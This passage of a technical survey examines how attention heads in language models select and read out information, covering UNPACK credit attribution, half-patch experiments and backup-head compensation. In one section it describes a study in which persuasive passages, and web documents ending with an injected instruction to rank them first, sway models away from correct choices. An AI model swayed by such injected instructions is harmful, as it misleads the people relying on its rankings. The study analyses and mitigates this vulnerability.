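An earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, its keys or its values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Wang and colleagues found all three. S-Inhibition heads influence the queries of Name Mover heads. Previous Token heads influence the keys of Induction heads, and both Duplicate Token heads and Induction heads influence the values of S-Inhibition heads.

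The circuit also depends on the prompt. Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small on many versions of the task, and the traces formed two clear groups, according to whether the correct name came first or second. One Name Mover head is active in both groups. When the correct name comes second, the Name Mover attends to it because four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the Name Mover relies on vaguer structural cues. The same head selects the right name for different reasons, so two prompts that involve the same heads don't necessarily involve the same mechanism. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the traces depended more on the wording than on the order of the names.

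### One rule for heads and feed-forward layers

The methods so far treat heads and feed-forward layers differently. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) makes the most direct use of the form they share. Its method, UNPACK, assumes only this form and the additive residual stream. It records the activations of all hidden units (attention weights and feed-forward activations) in one run and passes credit backwards from the predicted token's logit.

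Each component starts with its direct contribution to the logit as its credit $I$. The first stage divides this among the component's hidden units. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output row $r_i$, it receives

$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{a_i\,(r_i \cdot d)}{\sum_j a_j\,(r_j \cdot d)}$$

At the end of the model, $d$ is the direction that raises the target token's logit. Earlier in the model, $d$ is the output of the attention or feed-forward layer.

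In the worked example, softmax gave weights of 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71 to the rows $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the output was $(-0.67, 0.96)$. If this head is the only one in its layer and receives a credit of 1, the three positions get 0.18, −0.02 and 0.84. The second position gets negative credit because its row has a negative dot product with the output.

The second stage passes each unit's credit to the earlier components that built the unit. In a feed-forward layer, the unit's output row is a fixed parameter, so all the credit goes to the components that contributed to its score. In a head, the context supplies both the score and the row, and UNPACK divides the credit equally among three branches.

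| Branch | Quantity that UNPACK divides | Who receives the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Score | Components that wrote to the attended position |
| Query | Score | Components that wrote to the current position |
| Value | Squared length of the value vector | Components that wrote to the attended position |

The first position in the example would pass about 0.06 through each branch. The two stages repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. UNPACK needs one run of the model, with no gradients, training or second prompt.

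### How well the credit matches other evidence

Chen and colleagues first measured the strengths of the connections. For a feed-forward layer, they measured the size of the vector of scores that an earlier component produces. For a head, they measured how much the earlier component's contribution to the scores varies between positions, since adding the same amount to every score has no effect on softmax. They then removed each component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later feed-forward layers, and recorded how much the model's perplexity rose.

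In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the within-layer rank correlation between connection strength and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers. The test is less demanding than it may seem, because it used only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of strengths, which makes them easier to rank. Chen and colleagues don't compare their measure with a simpler one, such as the length of a component's output. The test also comes before any credit is passed, so it supports the connection strengths but not the two-stage procedure.

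The indirect-object task tests the procedure itself. Chen and colleagues started tracing at the heads Wang and colleagues had named, then ranked all earlier heads by the credit they received in the relevant branch. The table gives the median rank, over 100 prompts, of the highest-ranked head in the expected group.

| Connection | Branch | Rank without first-layer heads | Rank with first-layer heads |
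|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Query | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | Value | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | Value | 2 | 5 |
| Previous Token to Induction | Key | 3 | 7 |

Without the first layer, the expected group appeared in at least 95% of the traces for every connection. S-Inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the Name Movers' query branch. They appeared among the inputs to the key branch in only 48% of traces, and in those they ranked tenth. An observational method therefore recovered a distinction that originally required interventions, although the researchers already knew which heads and branches to check.

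In the last test, Chen and colleagues ranked whole tokens. For 300 sentences, they set token embeddings to zero one by one, once starting with the most credited token and once with the least credited. A bigger gap between the two resulting curves of the target's probability means a better ranking. UNPACK scored 0.085, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP, an established method with special propagation rules for attention, and −0.001 for a random order. But Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, even though the scores it gives tokens are never negative and don't depend on which token the model predicts. The test therefore can't show that UNPACK's branches or negative credits improve the ranking.

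Negative credit is more informative on the indirect-object task. Chen and colleagues traced the model's preference for the wrong name, "Bob", over "Alice". The first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%, slightly less than the 8.7% that the same position received for an unrelated name when no name was repeated. In three of the five Pythia models, the second "Bob" had negative credit, which fits the idea that repeating the name suppresses it.

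### The conventions behind the credit

Chen and colleagues chose to divide credit equally among the branches, and they never try another division. No division between selection and readout is uniquely correct, because a position's contribution would vanish if either its attention weight or its output row were zero. Even for a head that attends to the previous token whatever the text contains, equal division gives two thirds of the credit to the components that wrote its queries and keys. This choice can't have affected the ranks in the table, because each ranking uses a single branch. It could affect the token scores, which add up credit from all branches over many steps.

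UNPACK also limits how far credit can grow when contributions cancel. If two contributions are 5 and −4, dividing by their sum of 1 gives shares of 5 and −4, and repeating this over many layers would produce enormous numbers. For contributions $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ the method therefore divides by a number with the same sign as their sum and the size

$$\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\; 0.8 \sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

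In the example the floor is 7.2, so the shares become 0.69 and −0.56. These add up to only 0.14, and 86% of the credit is lost. On 15 short prompts, the token ranking was no better than chance without the floor and about equally good at every setting from 0.2 to 2, so the exact setting seems unimportant for ranking. But with the floor, the credits no longer add up to the logit they are supposed to explain.

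Using output rows in the first stage works better than using activations alone. If UNPACK divided credit by attention weight alone, the start of the text, where attention sinks form, would receive 28.9% of the positive credit on indirect-object prompts and would be the top token in 32% of them. With output rows, it receives 18.8% and is never the top token.

UNPACK's treatment of selections is a more serious problem. It holds the attention weights fixed, yet divides credit among the components that produce each score in proportion to their share of it. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of every position, and the others together add 1 at the attended position. The first component receives three quarters of the key branch's credit there, although removing it would leave the attention pattern unchanged. The measure of connection strength avoids this mistake by using only the variation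 between positions.

The value branch has a different weakness. It credits the components that wrote most of the value vector, whether or not that part affects the prediction. If a value contains both a name and its position in the sentence, the component that wrote the position can be credited for a logit that depends only on the name. Attribution graphs avoid this by following each path through the OV circuit to a particular target feature.

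### Credit that does not depend on the task

The ranks in the table got worse when the first layer was included because its heads receive so much credit. When Chen and colleagues traced back from the Name Movers through all three branches, the top five first-layer heads together received 55% of the credit, while the strongest S-Inhibition head received 1.5%.

To test whether this credit is related to the task, Chen and colleagues compared each prompt with a matched control in which no name is repeated. In the controls, a fourth-layer Duplicate Token head's share of the credit passed back from the S-Inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, but the first-layer heads still received credit in nearly every trace. They compare these first-layer heads to a bias term, which contributes the same amount whatever the input. UNPACK's treatment of scores may partly explain this, since a component that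 writes something similar at every position would receive credit for raising all the scores together.

A component with steady credit can still have a causal effect. In the ablation test, cutting the token embeddings off from the feed-forward layers raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in every Pythia model, so some of the earliest signals are essential for all text. The comparison shows only whether a component's contribution is specific to the task.

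The comparison may not always separate task-specific components from general-purpose ones. Two of the first-layer heads are Duplicate Token heads that Wang and colleagues had included in the circuit. When no name was repeated, one head's share of the credit fell by a quarter and the other's rose by a third, so the comparison would class both as general-purpose. They may contribute less to this task than path patching suggested, or they may write different information when a name repeats while receiving similar credit.

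Separating the two kinds of credit also requires a well-matched control prompt, although UNPACK was meant to make such prompts unnecessary. Chen and colleagues had no such prompt for a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. The expected groups of components again ranked near the top, but for most connections they did so only after the researchers removed the first layer and the embeddings from the ranking.

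## Intervening on selection and readout separately

Researchers can measure the effects of selection and readout separately by replacing a head's attention weights with those from another run while keeping its values, or by replacing the values while keeping the weights. An attribution method instead has to divide credit between the two by some rule.

### Two half-patches and a cross term

Suppose a model runs on two texts whose positions line up. In the first run, a head gives position $i$ the weight $a_i$ and reads the row $r_i = x_i W_V W_O$ from it. In the second run, these are $a'_i$ and $r'_i$. A pattern-only patch repeats the first run with the head's weights from the second, so the head writes $\sum_i a'_i r_i$. A value-only patch keeps the first run's weights and takes the rows from the second, which gives $\sum_i a_i r'_i$. Replacing the head's whole output with its output from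 the second run gives $\sum_i a'_i r'_i$.

Writing $a'_i = a_i + \Delta a_i$ and $r'_i = r_i + \Delta r_i$ and multiplying out, the difference between the two runs is

$$\sum_i a'_i r'_i - \sum_i a_i r_i = \underbrace{\sum_i \Delta a_i\, r_i}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{\sum_i a_i\, \Delta r_i}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \Delta a_i\, \Delta r_i}_{\text{cross}}$$

Each half-patch produces only its own term. The cross term appears only when both halves change together.

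In an example with two positions, the first position's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between runs, and its value rises from 1 to 3. The second position has the remaining weight and a value of zero in both runs.

| Weight | Value | Output | Change from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 (pattern) |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 (value) |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 (both) |

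The half-patches account for 1.0 of the 2.2, and the cross term is the other 1.2. The result depends on the direction of the patch. If we restore the old weight in the second run, the output falls from 2.4 to 0.6, a change of 1.8. The pattern therefore accounts for 27% of the difference when we patch the first run and 82% when we patch the second. For the value, the figures are 18% and 73%.

When the cross term is this large, there is no single answer to whether a change "is routing". Averaging the two directions gives 1.2 for the pattern and 1.0 for the value, which add up to 2.2, but this splits the cross term equally by convention. The question has a single answer when the rows barely differ between the runs, because the value and cross terms are then both close to zero.

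A pattern-only patch can also miss a change in selection. The weights sum to one in both runs, so the changes $\Delta a_i$ sum to zero, and any component shared by all the rows cancels from the change in output. For example, if a head moves its attention between two positions with identical rows, its output stays the same.

One can split the selection further, since each score depends on both a query and a key. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses a key patch, which recomputes a head's scores with the query from one run and the image's keys from the other. Because a score is a product of the query and the key, changing both together again produces a cross term.

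### Patches that predict a third answer

A pattern-only patch is most informative when it should produce an answer that neither run gives. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) sets up such a case in looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times, using texts that list links between letters. In one run, the model starts at C and the text links C to D. In the other, it starts at A, and the text links A to B and C to E.

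The second run normally gives B. If it is given the first run's attention pattern, its heads should look up C but find E, because the values still come from the second text. Replacing the heads' whole outputs should produce D instead. The pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases in one model and 71.1% in another, and the output patch produced D in 80.9% and 93.8%. Neither run gives E without patching, so the pattern patch can't have worked by copying an answer.

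In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations at one of ten positions, and the model had to report which one. They then set the attention weights of a few important heads by hand, putting all the attention on a position they chose and leaving the values unchanged. When the results were averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, the chosen position was the most frequent answer in all three models. These heads therefore seem to pass on the label of whichever position they select, so the detection of the altered position must show up in which position they select.

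### Persuasion as a change in selection

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used half-patches to study why models give up correct answers. Each multiple-choice question came with either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a particular wrong option. In a second task, the model chose the best of four web documents, one of which sometimes ended with an instruction to rank it first. The analysis covers only cases where the added text clearly changed the model's choice. For Llama 3 8B, these were 277 of 1,179 question-passage pairs.

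Sun and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its output from the neutral run and found that one or two heads in the middle layers of each model mattered most. They called these decision heads and examined each head's two circuits separately.

The OV circuit mostly copies what it reads. Before it acts, the vectors at the answer options already form four clusters, one for each option, along the three directions that matter for the choice. In Llama's decision head, the OV circuit mapped each option's average vector to almost the same direction as the head's output when the model chooses that option, with cosine similarities above 0.99. If the head only copies, persuasion should work by changing which option the head attends to.

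To test this, they copied the attention pattern from the neutral run into the persuaded run and left the values unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the probability of the original choice, compared with replacing the head's whole output.

| Decision head | Questions, whole output | Questions, pattern only | Documents, whole output | Documents, pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
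| Llama 3 8B | 47.4 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36.4 | 27.1 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, head 29 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, head 31 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The pattern alone recovers 71% to 89% of the effect on questions and 83% to 102% on documents, which is strong evidence that the effect comes mainly through selection. The values could still matter, because the remainder combines the value term with the cross term, and the two could cancel. A value-only patch from the neutral run would separate the two terms, but Sun and colleagues report only a weaker control.

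That control uses a single direction in the residual stream that largely determines which option a decision head selects. Sun and colleagues removed this direction from all the keys, then added it back at one option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. The models chose that option in 56% to 90% of cases on questions and 61% to 72% on documents, compared with 25% if the change had no effect. Adding the same direction to the values instead left the rate at 25%. The direction therefore acts through the keys. But Sun and colleagues found it by fitting the attention scores, so there was no reason to expect the OV circuit to respond to it. Another direction might well change the answer through the values.

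Changing selection alone can also make a model more resistant to persuasion. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the key matrices of the decision heads. On new questions with persuasive passages, accuracy rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, and the models kept at least 95% of their previously correct answers on neutral prompts. The correction was cruder on documents, where the models kept only 68% to 82% of their choices when there was no inserted instruction.

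### Counting symbols

The readout matters more in an experiment from *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026). Each prompt contains 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by 50 As. The paper measures how the count changes Pythia-410M's preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, so the experiment measures only the model's response to the count.

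For each order of the symbols, a search found 1 to 12 of the model's 384 heads whose removal eliminated 66% to 92% of this response. Li and colleagues then patched the attention pattern and the values of representative heads separately. A patch scores 1 if it reproduces the full effect of changing the count, and less if its effect is too small or too large.

| Order of the symbols | Heads patched | Pattern only | Values only |
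|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Cs first | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The values account for most of the effect in three of the orders, and both halves matter when the Cs come first. Li and colleagues warn that the two scores are not an additive decomposition. With the Bs first, replacing the single head's whole output scores 0.97, while the two half-patch scores add up to 1.23. If neither half-patch overshoots, either the cross term is negative or later layers respond nonlinearly.

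The result for Cs first is harder to interpret. Replacing the whole outputs of the first three heads chosen by the search scored only 0.40, less than either half-patch. If these are the same three heads, patching either half alone works better than patching both, and it would be meaningless to ask how much of the effect is selection. The split scores also have no error estimates, so their exact sizes are less reliable than the contrast between 0.12 and 0.92.

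### Blocking what a head attends to

An experimenter can also change selection by blocking chosen positions, masking them just as the causal mask hides later ones. In the two-layer form, this removes hidden units from the network. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. If the blocked positions had a total weight of 0.33, every other weight grows by a factor of $1/0.67 \approx 1.5$, so blocking also strengthens what the head writes from the other positions.

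*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used blocking on a task with many possible answers. The model, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and picks diagnosis codes from the 5,651 listed in its prompt. It writes each code, such as N18.9, one character at a time. The first letter gives the broad clinical area, and a later character may distinguish the code from a similar one that the model mentioned earlier, such as N18.1.

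Saha Roy took the eight heads, of the model's 1,600, that mattered most for the code's first letter and replaced their outputs with averages, which reduced the model's preference for that letter by 62%. Inserting the heads' original outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of the original preference. To exclude heads that matter everywhere, Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at places in the text where the model was not choosing a code. Even at those places, 309 heads had a statistically significant positive effect.

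One head that helps separate similar codes puts 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of the rival code, while random heads put 2% there. Blocking those positions removed the head's entire effect on the decision. Another head attends to the part of the list with the chosen first letter, and blocking that part removed 70% of its effect. Blocking comparable positions elsewhere removed none of either head's effect, so the attention that blocking redistributes can't explain the result.

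Blocking shows which positions a head depends on but not whether selection or readout matters, because it removes a position's weight and its contribution together. It also doesn't show what information the head takes from the position. When Saha Roy replaced the rival code in the earlier text, the preference for the right character fell, with no detectable difference between using a filler and using another code. The head may need something at that position without using the rival's identity. Saha Roy tested only three heads by blocking, so the roles of the others are inferred from their attention patterns.

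### Routing heads and writing heads

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from three families on pictures such as a blue strawberry, asking either what colour the object is or what colour it usually is. It kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions as intended. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of each model, strongly affected which answer the model gave. Removing the heads that supported the choice changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture.

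A few late heads directly promoted a colour. In over 80% of cases, the colour in the picture was among the 20 most extreme tokens in the difference between their outputs for the two questions. This was almost never true of most of the other important heads. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that earlier heads route information and later ones write the answer.

In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of the important heads' attention that went to the image was about 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the question was about the image. In the two PaliGemma models, this share hardly changed, although removing the heads was just as damaging. Lietzow and colleagues infer that PaliGemma changes the information the heads read from the image positions, so its routing happens in the readout.

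The models' attention masks may explain this. Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT use a causal mask. If the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions can't depend on the question, so the question can change what a head takes from the image only by changing the head's attention weights. PaliGemma lets image positions attend to the question, so the question can also change their values.

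The evidence for the split is indirect, because Lietzow and colleagues patched and removed whole heads. They identified routing heads partly by elimination, as heads that matter but do not directly promote the answer. Their attention measure sums attention over all image positions, so it would miss a PaliGemma head that shifts attention from one part of the strawberry to another. Patching only the attention pattern could detect that shift.

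### Why the results depend on the task

In all four studies, a small share of a model's heads accounts for most of the measured effect, and changing only the selection can change an answer. The studies differ on how much the readout contributes, and part of the difference probably comes from how the experimenters built their pairs of texts.

In the persuasion experiments, the answer options have the same wording in both prompts, so the value and cross terms can be large only if earlier layers change what the options' vectors contain. Most of the effect came from the attention pattern. In the counting experiments with a fixed order, 100 of the 200 positions hold a different symbol in the two prompts. A value-only patch therefore brings in the changed evidence directly, even if the head attends to all positions equally.

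A head that looks like a router in one experiment might therefore look like a writer in another. One could check this by testing the same head with two contrasts, one that changes the content at the attended positions and one that changes only the surrounding text. But the contrast can't be the whole explanation, because it changes the same number of symbols in both orders, Bs first or Cs first, yet the pattern-only score is 0.35 for one order and 0.72 for the other. The search selected different heads for the two orders, so the heads themselves probably differ in how much they rely on selection.

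### Compensation by later heads

If an intervention disables a head, later components may compensate. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later backup head adds nothing while the first head works but adds 2 when it is disabled. Removing the first head then lowers the logit by only 1, although that head contributed 3. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

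A similar effect can occur without a backup. Some heads reduce the probability of a token that earlier heads have promoted. If the earlier heads stop promoting it, these heads suppress it less, so its probability falls less than expected. Both effects can occur with half-patches, because later heads respond to a changed output whatever caused the change.

Freezing the attention patterns of later heads, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, reduces the problem, but the result then describes the head's effect in a model that can't readjust its attention. Another option is to test several heads together. In Qwen3 4B, replacing the outputs of the two decision heads separately recovered 28.0 and 36.0 percentage points on questions, while replacing both recovered 79.7. The two heads may partly compensate for each other. The extra gain could also come from the way logits turn into probabilities, since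 a second change in the logits in the same direction often has a larger effect near the point where the answer flips.

Text that a model has already written can also serve as a backup. When Saha Roy cut the model off early and forced it to name a code, removing 16 middle-layer heads reversed its preference for the right first letter. Removing the same heads did only 23% as much damage when the model's original reasoning stayed in place and it wrote the code at the usual point. Later heads could apparently recover the choice from the written reasoning.

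*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) reports a more extreme case in Gemma 4 26B. The model had to choose which of two pictures shared an abstract pattern with two examples. Setting three heads to zero reduced its direct answers to chance. With those heads at zero, it still chose the matching pattern every time when it could reason in writing first.

### Combinations that may not occur naturally

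Patching only a head's attention weights, or only its values, combines weights from one text with values from another, and there may be no text that produces that combination. If so, later layers receive a vector unlike any in training, and we may learn little about the model's normal operation from how they respond. Putting all of a head's attention on one position and adding a direction at eight times its usual standard deviation both carry this risk. The persuasion patches are probably safer, because the options' values should be similar in both runs.

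Persuasive and neutral prompts can differ in length, and for the questions, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention weights only on the list of answers. Unless the experimenter rescales the remaining weights, copying only part of a pattern means the weights no longer sum to one, so the head's output may be larger or smaller than any it could produce by itself.

An unnatural combination is less worrying when the account predicts a specific result in advance. Almost any damage could lower overall accuracy, but random disruption would rarely make the looped transformers produce the letter E, let alone in more than 70% of cases.

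### Selections with earlier causes

A successful pattern-only patch shows that a head's selection affects the answer, but an earlier layer may be causing that selection. Sun and colleagues traced the change in the decision heads' attention back to earlier heads. They first made the persuasive passage vaguer, in one example replacing "Christopher Columbus" with "a person" in the passage but keeping the name among the answer options. They then copied the attention outputs of earlier layers between runs with the two versions, at the answer options only.

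These copies changed the answer. Freezing the decision heads' attention patterns removed most of the change, and putting only the altered patterns into an otherwise untouched run restored much of it. Earlier heads thus write something at the options that alters the options' keys, and the decision heads then select a different option. A decision head's selection is therefore also the result of earlier heads' readouts.

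The chain is incomplete. Sun and colleagues chose eight earlier heads in each model and copied their outputs together. Copying from the vague passage to the named one reproduced 72% of the difference in the correct answer's probability in Llama but only 12% in Gemma. Copying in the opposite direction reproduced 46% in Llama and 63% in Gemma. The same heads can therefore seem nearly irrelevant or very important depending on the direction of the patch, as in the example with a weight and a value.

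Changed values can also have earlier causes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* takes the new values from a run that differs from the original only in the outputs of a few earlier heads, so any effect of the value patch can be traced to those heads.

Information can also reach a head indirectly, through other positions that already contain it. Saha Roy stopped chosen heads in smaller models from attending to the evidence for a diagnosis while the models wrote their answers, and found no selective effect. The models had already processed the whole summary by then, so other positions could still hold information from the blocked ones.
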